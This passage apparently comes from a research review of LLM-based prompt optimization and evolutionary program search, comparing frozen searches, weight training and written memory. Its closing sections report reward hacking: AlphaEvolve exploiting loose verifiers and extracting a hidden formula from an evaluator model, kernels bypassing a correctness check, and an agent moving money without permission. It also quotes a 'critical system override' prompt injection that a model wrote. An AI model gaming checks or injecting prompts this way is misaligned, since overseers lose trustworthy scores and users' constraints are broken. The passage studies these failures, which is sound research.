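Models' own diagnoses are less reliable. In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 explain a weaker model's errors and rewrite its prompt. When they replaced the real errors with fake ones, made by flipping the weaker model's answers, the results were about the same on three of four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. After the first step, more than half of GPT-4's criticisms of a prompt repeated earlier ones. On a counting task, it kept warning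 that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one, even when the prompt already covered this.

Paraphrasing prompts and keeping the best did about as well on many of the tasks. But paraphrasing a prompt that GPT-4 had revised once or twice usually gave better results than paraphrasing the original, so the revisions had added something useful. Current models may diagnose errors better than these much older ones.

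The term "textual gradient" is also disputed. *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) traces it to Pryzant and colleagues, who used it in 2023 for feedback on how to improve a prompt. In neural-network training, the chain rule carries gradients backward from the error through every layer, and some prompt optimizers imitate this. *LLM-AutoDiff* (Yin and Wang, 2025), for instance, uses a model to pass criticism of the final answer back through every step of a system, including steps such as document retrieval that have no prompt to change.

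*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the gradient analogy by training on wrong answers, which should ruin a search that follows gradients. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators, and found no significant loss of accuracy on any of these tasks. Leaving out the answers altogether did reduce accuracy on the logic puzzles. When they trained on the same 30 examples for ten passes, the model neither overfitted to correct answers nor learned consistently wrong ones. Their tests could reliably detect only large effects, but a real gradient should produce large effects here.

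Melcer and colleagues conclude that the rewrites mostly improve formatting and general advice, such as reasoning step by step. In two of the three tasks, accuracy rose even when the model had to improve the prompt without seeing any examples. Feedback often helped more, though, so the examples were useful even when their answers were wrong. The examples may have shown the model what the task was like, as the training problems did in OPRO.

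One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles contains a false claim. In these puzzles, some characters lie and others tell the truth, and occasionally there is no way to tell which. During one search, Claude answered "unknown" for all three characters. A second copy of Claude, acting as critic, wrongly said that the puzzle had a definite answer for each. The next prompt included the claim that such puzzles always have definite answers, and accuracy rose because Claude had been answering "unknown" far too often.

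These findings weaken the gradient metaphor more than they weaken GEPA, because GEPA tests its rewrites and can benefit from a bad explanation if the resulting prompt works. But they cast doubt on the idea that GEPA's gains come from understanding particular failures. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' tests, prompts evolved for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the gain from prompts evolved for GPT-4.1 mini itself. Since the advice in these prompts transfers so well between models, it is probably mostly about the task.

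### Replications on newer models

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer open models, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the prompts:

| Task | Model | Starting prompt | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 90.8 |
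| MATH-500 | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 90.4 |

Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA on a version of HotpotQA that supplies ten paragraphs, including the two that contain the answer. GEPA found nothing better than the starting prompt for Qwen, and its prompt for DeepSeek made no significant difference. These results are consistent with the 20-point gain in the original experiments, where the system had to find the documents, because supplying the paragraphs left no search strategy to learn.

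The gains on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, are statistically solid, but DeepSeek's came largely from formatting. Its new prompt required a bare answer in a box, exact values instead of decimals, and a set style for multiple-choice letters. The share of responses with a readable boxed answer rose from 90.4% to 94.0%, which could account for more than half of the 5.6-point gain. Qwen improved most on the hardest problems, which may point to better reasoning, although the experiment doesn't rule out formatting as the cause.

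Formatting can greatly affect scores. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful prompts and found one that added irrelevant trivia to the instructions and cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

Luck can inflate GEPA's validation scores, as it can OPRO's training scores. Giummarra and colleagues estimate that the best of k candidates that are no better than the original will seem better on n validation examples by roughly

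(σ / √n) √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences in score on individual examples. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, this gives 3.8 points, well above the 1.3 points that GEPA gained in validation. On MATH-500, the validation gain was 6.0 points against an expected 3.4 from luck, and it held up on new problems.

Larger validation sets reduce this error but use up the budget. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that 15 of 21 GEPA runs (71%) returned their five-word starting prompt unchanged when limited to 250 calls, compared with 5% of runs at 1,000 calls. GEPA needs far fewer trials than reinforcement learning but still needs several hundred.

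### When training continues for longer

Tiwari and colleagues, who include GEPA's lead author, write that prompt optimization alone typically can't match the gains from changing a model's weights. Their method alternates between the two. GEPA evolves several prompts, the model trains with them for six steps, and GEPA then resumes from those prompts with the updated model. They compared this method with reinforcement learning alone in runs of up to 1,500 steps, three times as long as the GRPO runs in the GEPA experiments. Curves fitted to the results projected a higher final accuracy for the combined method on all three main tasks.

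They then tested the trained weights and the evolved prompts separately. On a hard version of HoVer, the trained weights with the original prompt reached 11.6%, the original weights with the evolved prompts reached 10.6%, and the two together reached 21.2%. Because the weights and prompts were developed together, neither separate figure shows what one method could have achieved alone.

On mathematics, almost all of the improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from changes to the weights. The only task on which GRPO beat GEPA was also in mathematics, which fits the idea that a prompt can describe a task but can't easily supply a skill the model lacks. But the model in this experiment was unusually poor at following instructions, and Tiwari and colleagues think this limited what the prompts could add.

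## ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover: the same search with and without weight updates

The GEPA experiments compared two methods that differ in nearly everything, including the feedback they use. Running the same search with and without training tests more directly what weight updates add to feedback in the prompt. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly on the kinds of mathematical and programming problems that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve were applied to.

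### EvoTune: pausing the search to train

*Algorithm Discovery with LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) adds training to a search like FunSearch. Its system, EvoTune, prompts the model with two earlier programs and their scores, and instructs it to look for patterns that separate good programs from worse ones. EvoTune pauses the search at regular intervals to fine-tune the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring answer more probable relative to the lower-scoring one. Each round of training starts from the original model and uses good programs from the whole search. A strong penalty keeps the new model close to the original, so that its programs stay varied.

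Surina and colleagues ran the search ten times with training and ten times without for each of nine combinations of task and model. The tasks were bin packing, a route problem and fitting small blocks onto a grid, and the models had 1 to 3.8 billion parameters. These are the results for bin packing with Llama 3.2 1B. They show how far the 50 best programs were from an ideal packing on average, so lower is better:

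| Programs sampled | Frozen model | With training |
|---|---|---|
| 9,600 | 5.08 | 4.96 |
| 16,000 | 4.67 | 4.11 |
| 22,400 | 4.35 | 3.73 |

The search with training did better than the frozen search in all nine combinations at all three budgets. Between the smallest and largest budgets, its lead grew in seven combinations (only slightly in one), stayed the same in one and shrank in one. In eight combinations, it had better programs after 16,000 samples than the frozen search had after 22,400. But these budgets don't include the computation for training, so a frozen search with 40% more samples might still use less computation overall.

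The average score over the top 50 programs may overstate the benefit of training, because a search needs only one excellent program. Surina and colleagues report that nearly every training run raised the average score of the model's programs, but raising the scores of the best programs took more careful tuning. They also tried putting more examples in the prompt instead of training, but this made little difference.

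### ThetaEvolve: training on every batch

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains the model after every batch of programs. Its system simplifies OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and stores up to 10,000 programs instead of 70. At each step, the model writes 16 children for each of 32 parents, for a total of 512 programs. The system then trains the model with GRPO, treating the 16 children of each parent as one group.

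When the parent program is close to the record, this kind of training teaches the model to copy it. Most real edits make the program worse, so a copy scores above its group's average and GRPO reinforces it. ThetaEvolve therefore gives a negative reward to any child that matches a stored program apart from comments. The check covers every stored program because training could also make the model memorize earlier successes.

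Wang and colleagues tested two small models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on four problems. Two are autocorrelation inequalities, where the program searches for a function that gives a tighter bound. In the Hadamard problem, the program fills a 29 × 29 grid with 1s and −1s to make the determinant as large as possible. The table gives averages over three runs. In the last column, the frozen search ran for three times as many steps with the smaller model and 100 steps instead of 65 with the larger one.

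| Problem (better direction) | Model | With training | Frozen, same steps | Frozen, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher) | 1.5 billion | 2.350 | 2.027 | 2.099 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 8 billion | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5 billion | 1.641 | 1.683 | 1.677 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 8 billion | 1.521 | 1.550 | 1.549 |
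| Hadamard (higher) | 1.5 billion | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.492 |
| Hadamard (higher) | 8 billion | 0.570 | 0.550 | 0.552 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 8 billion | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |

Training had the better average in all seven rows when the number of steps was equal, and in six when the frozen search ran longer. In the seventh, the smaller model on the Hadamard problem, the frozen search had the better average after three times as many steps. On the third autocorrelation inequality, the larger model's frozen search had stalled. Another 35 steps improved its average by less than 0.001, while training improved it by almost 0.03.

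Weight updates make the largest difference for the smaller model on circle packing. The larger model almost reaches the best known packing with or without them, which leaves little room for improvement.

ThetaEvolve's best-known results did not depend on training. Wang and colleagues report new records with the 8-billion-parameter model on circle packing and the first autocorrelation inequality. The search also beat AlphaEvolve on circle packing when the model was frozen. For the autocorrelation inequality, they used only a frozen model, which slightly improved a construction that AlphaEvolve had found.

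### What the model learned

A search that trains its model also collects better programs, so a higher score doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the weights. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues took the 1.5-billion-parameter model from step 150 of its best circle-packing run, froze it and started a new search from the original starting program. Scores rose faster than in the runs with training, and the best score was higher than the untrained model's, though slightly below that of the full training run. Since the new search inherited no stored programs, the advantage must have come from the weights.

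The frozen model trained on circle packing also did better than the untrained one on other problems, where its average often matched or beat that of models trained on those problems. It had evidently learned something general about improving programs, rather than just memorizing good circle-packing programs.

That general skill may be fairly basic. In one control, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model just for writing correctly formatted edits that changed the program. On the third autocorrelation inequality, this did no better than the frozen model (an average of 1.678 compared with 1.677), so ordinary training must teach more than formatting. But the control also gave full reward to programs that crashed or returned invalid solutions. Ordinary training penalizes these, so it could have helped largely by teaching a small model to write programs that run.

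In another control, Wang and colleagues trained a model that always started from the original program instead of from stored ones. It did much worse than ThetaEvolve with training, and it did worse than ThetaEvolve even when ThetaEvolve's model was frozen. A single answer almost never combines many improvements, so training has little to reinforce without stored programs to build on.

### TTT-Discover: training for the best result

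Standard reinforcement learning raises the average score, which is the wrong goal for a search that keeps only its best result. TTT-Discover, the system that Yuksekgonul and colleagues built, uses a different objective. For a parent s, it maximizes

J(θ) = log E[exp(β · score(x′))]

where E is again the average over the candidates x′ that the model writes. When β is close to zero, this is equivalent to maximizing the average, and as β grows it comes to depend only on the best attempts.

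Suppose one version of the model always scores 0.9, and another scores 1 in one attempt out of ten and 0 in the rest. Their averages are 0.9 and 0.1, but over hundreds of attempts the second is almost certain to find the better solution. With β = 50, J/β is 0.90 for the first version and 0.95 for the second, so training favors the second. With β = 10, the values are 0.90 and 0.77, so training favors the first. TTT-Discover adjusts β for each parent because a large value makes training unstable early on, and a small one gives too weak a training signal once improvements become tiny.

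The rule for choosing parents also looks for the best outcome. It rates each stored solution s by

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best score among the solution's children, or its own score if it has none. P(s) is higher for solutions that rank higher. The count n(s) is how many times the search has built on the solution or its descendants, T is how many times it has built on any solution, and c sets how much the search explores. Like ShinkaEvolve's rule, this one favors good solutions that the search has rarely used.

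Each run takes 50 steps. At each step, the model writes 64 candidates for each of eight parents, so a full run produces 25,600 candidates. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, a run costs around $500.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared versions of the system on one task, writing a fast routine for graphics processors. The fastest human entry in a competition took 1,371 microseconds. All the versions in the table used the same number of samples:

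| Starts from earlier solutions | Training | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 5,352 |
| No | TTT-Discover's objective | 5,274 |
| Yes | None | 2,061 |
| Yes | Average score | 1,986 |
| Yes | TTT-Discover's objective, fixed β | 1,484 |
| Yes | TTT-Discover's objective, adjusted β | 1,203 |

Without training, building on earlier solutions made the routine 2.6 times as fast, and adding training made it another 1.7 times as fast. Training without earlier solutions achieved almost nothing, as in ThetaEvolve's control. Training for the average score, as standard reinforcement learning does, also hardly helped, so a comparison that used only that method would have found little benefit from changing the weights. Each row seems to come from a single run, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker versions. Still, the gap between 2,061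 and 1,203 is the best evidence that training can help a large model as well as a small one.

TTT-Discover's other comparisons are harder to interpret. The method beat repeated sampling with the same number of attempts on every mathematical problem where the paper reports both, but repeated sampling lacks the stored solutions as well as the training. OpenEvolve, run with the same number of samples, came close on a biology task of removing noise from measurements of gene activity. It scored 0.70 and 0.71 on two datasets, against TTT-Discover's 0.71 and 0.73. OpenEvolve was further behind on mathematics, but its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of room before finishing its answer.

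An objective that rewards only the best attempts could also make the model repeat itself. *CURIO* (2026) adds a training signal for curiosity to this kind of search. On circle packing and Erdős's minimum overlap problem, its programs were more varied than TTT-Discover's at every stage shown. Training doesn't necessarily reduce variety, though, since EvoTune's programs had more distinct scores with training than without.

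### Written lessons in place of training

The frozen searches in these experiments kept old programs but hardly any conclusions about them. In October 2026, *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) challenged the case for training by giving a frozen model a better memory. Their method, Test-Time Memory Evolution, runs inside TTT-Discover or ThetaEvolve, with the training turned off. Every two steps, the model updates two sets of notes:

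- Guidelines are short practical lessons from recent successes and failures, such as not giving a particular Python function an argument that it doesn't accept. The memory holds at most 24 and drops any that the search hasn't confirmed for more than 20 steps.
- Strategies are ideas behind successful edits. The model compares each improved program with its parent, describes what changed and groups similar ideas together. One example is to use all the highest points of a curve when working out how to lower its peak, instead of picking one of them.

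Before the model edits a program, a separate call chooses a strategy that might help and turns it into an instruction for that program. Half of the new candidates follow such an instruction, and the other half follow only the guidelines.

Liu and colleagues report these best scores. They took the results with training from the original papers and ran the other two versions themselves.

| Problem (better direction) | System and model | With training | Frozen | Frozen with memory |
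|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower) | TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | 0.380932 | 0.380957 | 0.380927 |
| Minimum overlap (lower) | TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 0.380945 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | 1.50525 | 1.50524 | 1.50433 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | 1.50287 | 1.50597 | 1.50275 |
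| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | 0.9472 | 0.9448 | 0.9492 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | 0.9591 | 0.9537 | 0.9608 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | ThetaEvolve, 8 billion | 0.9469 | 0.9474 | 0.9481 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | ThetaEvolve, 8 billion | 1.4930 | 1.5193 | 1.4642 |
| Hadamard (higher) | ThetaEvolve, 8 billion | 0.5764 | 0.5711 | 0.5799 |

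The frozen model with memory had the best score in every row. Liu and colleagues measured computation and time on three of the problems, using Qwen3-8B in TTT-Discover. On those three, the frozen model with memory needed 83% to 85% less computation than training and took about half the time, excluding program evaluation.

### How strong is the challenge?

Most of the margins over training are tiny, and the scores come from different laboratories. On the second autocorrelation inequality in ThetaEvolve, for example, Liu and colleagues' plain frozen search scored 0.9474 in a single run, which already beat the published result with training. Wang and colleagues had run a frozen search three times with the same model and number of steps, and their best score was 0.9433. The two laboratories' frozen searches therefore differ by more than three times memory's lead over training, so an unnoticed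 difference in set-up could explain that lead.

The time limits for evaluation may have differed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that each mathematical program had ten minutes to run. Liu and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds and list the same limit for the original system, citing its released code. If the published results did use the shorter limit, the extra time would favor the new runs, because these programs spend most of their time refining a construction.

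The challenge is stronger because Liu and colleagues ran their versions only once, while the ThetaEvolve results with training are the best of three runs, and memory still did better. Its lead on the third autocorrelation inequality, 0.029, is also large for this problem, about the same as the difference between the best and the average of Wang and colleagues' runs with training.

The comparison between the last two columns is cleaner because Liu and colleagues ran both versions with the same settings. Memory improved the result in all nine rows, which would happen once in 512 times if each row were an independent coin toss. This is good evidence that written lessons help a search with frozen weights, although the version with memory also makes extra model calls to write and choose them.

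The table is also a rough check on the earlier claims for training. The published results with training beat Liu and colleagues' frozen search in seven rows, practically tie it in one, and lose to it in one. Training therefore seems to improve a search that stores only programs and their scores, but written notes may provide much the same benefit.

Liu and colleagues' ablations are less consistent. On the minimum overlap problem with gpt-oss-120b, either set of notes alone produced nearly the full gain, but on the first autocorrelation inequality, most of the gain required both. Each version was run only once, so this difference could be due to chance.

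Liu and colleagues also combined memory with training, using Qwen3-8B, and the combination did worse than memory alone on both problems they tried. On the second autocorrelation inequality it scored 0.9441, slightly below the frozen search without memory or training. This might mean that training interferes with the use of notes, but Tiwari and colleagues found that evolving prompts and training weights together worked better than training alone. Or Liu and colleagues' training may have worked less well than the original, in which case a fresh run of training alone might also have fallen short of the published score. Their tables don't include a score for training alone, so it is hard to tell.

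The saving in computation is better supported than the lead in scores. Even if the two methods found equally good solutions, a search with memory and frozen weights could run about six times with the computation used by one training run, provided that evaluation takes little computation. Results vary a lot between runs, so the best of six could be considerably better than a single one. But all five problems are mathematical constructions, and Liu and colleagues did not test the graphics-processor task on which training had helped TTT-Discover most.

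### Training only part of the system

Some newer systems freeze the model that writes the programs and train a smaller or separate model to guide it. In PACEvolve++, the trained adviser model proposes ideas, judges whether they are new and chooses one to try, and a stronger frozen model turns that idea into code. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a small model's programs often fail because of coding errors, so the model learns little about which ideas were good. Separating the two jobs makes the score a better measure of the idea's quality.

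PACEvolve++ is designed for tasks where one evaluation can take minutes or hours, which rules out generating 512 candidates per step. Small groups make GRPO unreliable, especially late in a search, when all the scores are similar. If two attempts score 0.950 and 0.951, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, as it would for 0.2 and 0.8, so it can amplify a meaningless difference. PACEvolve++ first rewards each attempt by its plain difference from the group average, then gradually shifts to rewarding attempts for how much they add to the best result in a group. Yan and colleagues tested it on balancing work across processors, recommending products and predicting which changes improve a protein. They report faster progress and better results than an evolutionary search that used frozen frontier models.

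*HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write the harness, meaning the instructions, tools and settings that control how another model searches. A harness for circle packing could include advice to fill the edges first. The main experiments use a 9-billion-parameter model in both roles and train only the copy that writes harnesses. In each round, this copy writes 32 harnesses. The frozen copy uses each one to search from the best program so far, and the improvement becomes the reward for that harness.

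Ma and colleagues compared three places to put the information from the scores: the weights of the model that solves the problem, the weights of the model that writes the harness, and the prompt of a frozen harness writer. All three versions had 320 attempts in total, counting attempts to write a harness as well as attempts to solve the problem. These are their scores after 128 attempts, on a normalized scale:

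| What changes | Minimum overlap | Second autocorrelation inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the harness writer | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Prompt of the harness writer | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Weights of the problem solver | below the plotted range | 0.26 |

Training the harness writer also gave the best final result on both problems. But each version ran only once, and the small budget put the version that trains the problem solver at a disadvantage. TTT-Discover uses 512 candidates per update and 25,600 in all, while this version had 16 attempts per update, although each attempt could test up to 20 programs. The experiment shows that training the solver works poorly on a very small budget, and that changing only the prompt does better.

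In a broader comparison on 13 tasks, letting a frozen model rewrite the harness improved on the original harness in 12, and training the harness writer improved on the frozen writer in 11. On circle packing, the score rose from 1.478 to 2.370 with a frozen writer and to 2.636 with training. In ten of the 13 tasks, the frozen writer's gain over the original harness was larger than the further gain from training. Most of the improvement in those tasks therefore needed no weight updates, though this doesn't mean that training was less useful, because later gains are harder to make. The clearest exception was the Hadamard problem, where the frozen writer raised the score from 0.361 to 0.517 and training raised it to 0.921.

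A harness is also easier to reuse than weights, because it consists of text and code that another model can use. Ma and colleagues gave harnesses developed for the 9-billion-parameter model to five other models without further training. Each model's average score across 11 tasks rose, by 1.2 to 13.4 points, and the model that called the new tools most often gained the most. They ran only one search per model with each harness, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

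## When the search exploits errors in the score

All of these searches, with or without training, raise the evaluator's score even where it no longer measures what people want. This is usually called reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes as improving a proxy that is easy to evaluate without improving the real objective, or even while harming it. One example is LLM-SR's formulas that called a ready-made function for the acceleration. Noisy scores cause a separate problem, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates may keep one that scored well only by luck.

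### Loose verifiers in AlphaEvolve

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and described a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited errors in their set-up instead of solving the problem. This happened in the first problem they attempted, which was to find how large a function's overlap with shifted copies of itself can stay throughout a range of shifts. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the relevant areas numerically. The search always eventually found a highly irregular function whose estimated score was impossibly high.

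Numerical integration estimates the area under a curve from its height at a limited number of points. If an evaluator measures the height at 100 evenly spaced points, a curve with a thin spike at each point seems to have a large area, though its true area is almost zero. Step functions with fixed step widths avoid this because a program can calculate their areas exactly. Georgiev and colleagues say they would use step functions if they tried the problem again, since these gave them better bounds on several related problems.

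Another error came from how an evaluator connected correct results. The task was to find the fewest triangles a network can have when it contains a given share of all possible links. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each of which gave one point on a graph of triangles against links. The evaluator connected the points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath. But the true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it, through combinations that no network has. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and it scored better than the proven optimum.

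Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score using two facts about the true curve: it never falls as the share of links grows, and it never rises more than three times as fast as that share. Each point therefore sets a ceiling on the curve to its left and right. The new evaluator measured the area under all these ceilings, which can't be smaller than the true area, and the search then converged to the correct curve. The researchers had noticed the error because mathematicians already knew the answer, but on an open problem the faulty score could at first have been mistaken for a record.

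The score included other safeguards from the start. In the problem of arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, the search could exploit rounding errors by making cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a box 100 units wide. In a problem about points in the plane, the evaluator rejected any arrangement where two points nearly coincided or three points formed a very thin triangle.

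An evaluator that contains a language model is harder to protect from exploitation. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program could evaluate the function at a point, or ask a simple question of a cheap language model that knew the formula and had instructions not to reveal it. After a while, the evolved programs phrased their questions so that the model sometimes revealed the formula. For example, when asked whether the function was periodic, it might begin its answer by naming the function as 1/(x+6). The best programs were then the ones that tricked the model fastest. Georgiev and colleagues restricted the answers to "yes" and "no" and counted anything else as "yes". This worked better, but the model often gave wrong answers, so the feedback was still unreliable.

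### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, announced a system that evolves kernels written with CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors. A kernel is a small program that carries out a single operation on the processor. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported a median speedup of 1.34 times over PyTorch, the standard software, and speedups of up to 381 times on some operations. They also released about 30,000 kernels as a "verified" dataset.

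According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined the kernels noticed that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana AI confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), writing that combining evolution with language models is powerful but "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The search rewarded speed among kernels that gave the right answer, but a kernel that avoids the check can skip the calculation and be almost arbitrarily fast.

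*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the company's revised report, gives results for a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing problems. The average speedup was 3.13 times over all the tasks, but only 1.49 times without the tasks that had loopholes. Individual kernels had reached fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

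Many of these loopholes were in the tasks themselves. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had found about 40 problematic tasks in KernelBench. Some had outputs so small that rounding errors could exceed them. If the check accepts errors of up to 0.01 and the correct outputs are all around 0.001, a kernel that returns zeros passes without calculating anything. Other tasks gave nearly the same output for every random input, so a kernel could return a stored answer. Each task also used only one input configuration.

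An evolutionary loop can spread an exploit once it finds one. Lange and colleagues' system shows the model up to five earlier kernels that passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest. A very fast kernel that passed through an exploit would go at the end of that list, where Kwon and colleagues found the most copying. Lange and colleagues don't report how often exploits spread this way, but the selection rule would not prevent it.

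### Reward hacking in the prompt

A search can also undermine its real goal when the evaluator works as written. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) is an early experimental demonstration. In one experiment, models with fixed weights repeatedly rewrote social media posts to attract more engagement, with earlier posts in the prompt. The posts became more engaging and more toxic. In other experiments, an agent received error messages when its actions failed, and its attempts to get around the errors led to more violations of its user's constraints. For example, an agent that couldn't pay a bill because of a low balance might move money from another account without permission.

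No weights changed in these experiments, so the feedback in the prompt was enough to produce the effect. Unlike in the kernel experiments, the problem was that the score left out something people cared about, not that it contained a programming error. More exact arithmetic or a stricter correctness check would not have fixed the engagement score.

### Selecting the luckiest candidate

Gideoni and colleagues found that a search can fail even when its score has no loophole and omits no goal. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS, and independent sampling from a fixed prompt as ways to search for agentic scaffolds, which are programs that make a series of language-model calls to solve a problem. The scaffolds used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each search selected the scaffold with the highest accuracy on the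 2024 competition, averaged over three evaluations, and the researchers then tested that scaffold on the 2025 competition.

The accuracy of all three chosen scaffolds fell by more than 10 points. Gideoni and colleagues compared these with majority voting, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Its accuracy fell by only about 5 points, and it beat all three searches on the 2025 problems. With three evaluations, independent sampling had looked like the best search. When the researchers evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times, all three 2024 scores were lower than first reported, and independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve were indistinguishable. In a single run of each, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

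Selection on noise can explain a drop of this size. Suppose a search tries 50 scaffolds, each with a true accuracy of 40%. Gideoni and colleagues' figures for majority voting imply that an average of three evaluations has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The highest of 50 independent scores is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score about 45% in the search but average 40% when evaluated again. Majority voting's fall suggests that the 2025 problems were about 5 points harder, so the two effects together would lower the winner's score by about 10 points.

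Noise also makes the search miss real improvements. If one of the 50 scaffolds were truly 43% accurate and the others 40%, it would score highest only about 21% of the time with three evaluations and 58% with ten. The same effect contributes to the gap between OPRO's training and test scores. A more elaborate search can't fix this by generating better variations on the winner, because the winner may be no better than the candidates it replaced.

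Reducing the standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 evaluations per scaffold, which is expensive because a single pass of the search's usual evaluation costs $1 to $10. Gideoni and colleagues therefore recommend an evaluation cascade, which tests every scaffold briefly and then retests only the most promising. With 50 scaffolds, evaluating each one three times and the top ten another ten times takes 250 evaluations, instead of the 500 needed to evaluate every scaffold ten times.

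They also changed how the search picks a winner. A scaffold that is 12% accurate in nine runs out of ten and 100% accurate in the other has a higher average than one that always scores 20%, but it scores lower in nine runs out of ten. They instead choose the scaffold that would most often beat all the others in a single run. With this rule and the cascade, independent sampling, the simplest of the three methods of generating candidates, found a scaffold that did better on the test problems than any chosen without them, and about as well as majority voting with ten answers. The improvement came entirely from how they measured and chose the candidates.

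### Would random mutation find the same exploits?

Evolutionary search also finds exploits when mutation is random. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many cases from before language models were used for mutation. In one, an evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output stored in files. One program evolved to delete the files, and the evaluator then gave it and its competitors perfect scores.

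Random edits could probably have found some of the exploits in AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer. In the triangle problem, moving a point slightly changes the area slightly, so any method that keeps improvements could gradually move toward exploiting the flaw. Making a kernel skip part of its work may take only a deletion, which random operators often make. A language model has a greater advantage when the exploit has several parts that are useless on their own. For example, random changes to characters would almost never produce an English sentence that makes another model ignore its instructions.

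Language models can also find exploits without a long search. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Frontier models given only the task description could cheat on 323 of them, or 16%. The study did not run evolutionary searches or compare the models with random edits, but the result suggests that a model's first proposals may already contain exploits, which selection would then keep.

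To compare the operators directly, researchers could plant a known flaw in an evaluator, run the same loop with a language model and with a random operator, and count how many candidates each needs to find the flaw. Running the model without feedback would also show whether it needs the scores to find the flaw or would find it without them. The FunSearch paper made this kind of comparison with random mutation, but it measured progress on the intended problem.

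### Does the model know it is cheating?

A high score from an exploit doesn't show that the model identified the flaw. The irregular functions in AlphaEvolve's first problem could have come from ordinary attempts at improvement, with selection keeping the ones the evaluator overrated. The search as a whole would then have exploited the error without any single model call targeting it.

A logic puzzle that Georgiev and colleagues invented provides much better evidence of recognition. Three guards stand in front of three doors with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind the first door. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that could ask two yes-or-no questions before it opened a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements.

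The search found a logically perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average because the cheap models misunderstood its nested questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The model that wrote the programs then proposed a prompt injection, text designed to make another model disregard its instructions. It wrote, "Instead of playing within the rules of the logic puzzle ..." The final program told the guard that a "critical system override" required truthful answers, and earned $110 every time.

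The model described this plan as breaking the rules of the puzzle, so it evidently recognized the plan as an exploit. It is less clear whether it also recognized that the researchers would object. They report no instruction against manipulating the guards, and the honest strategy had failed only because the guards were unreliable. A model's written explanation is also imperfect evidence of what caused its output, though a plan written before the program is more convincing than an excuse written afterward.

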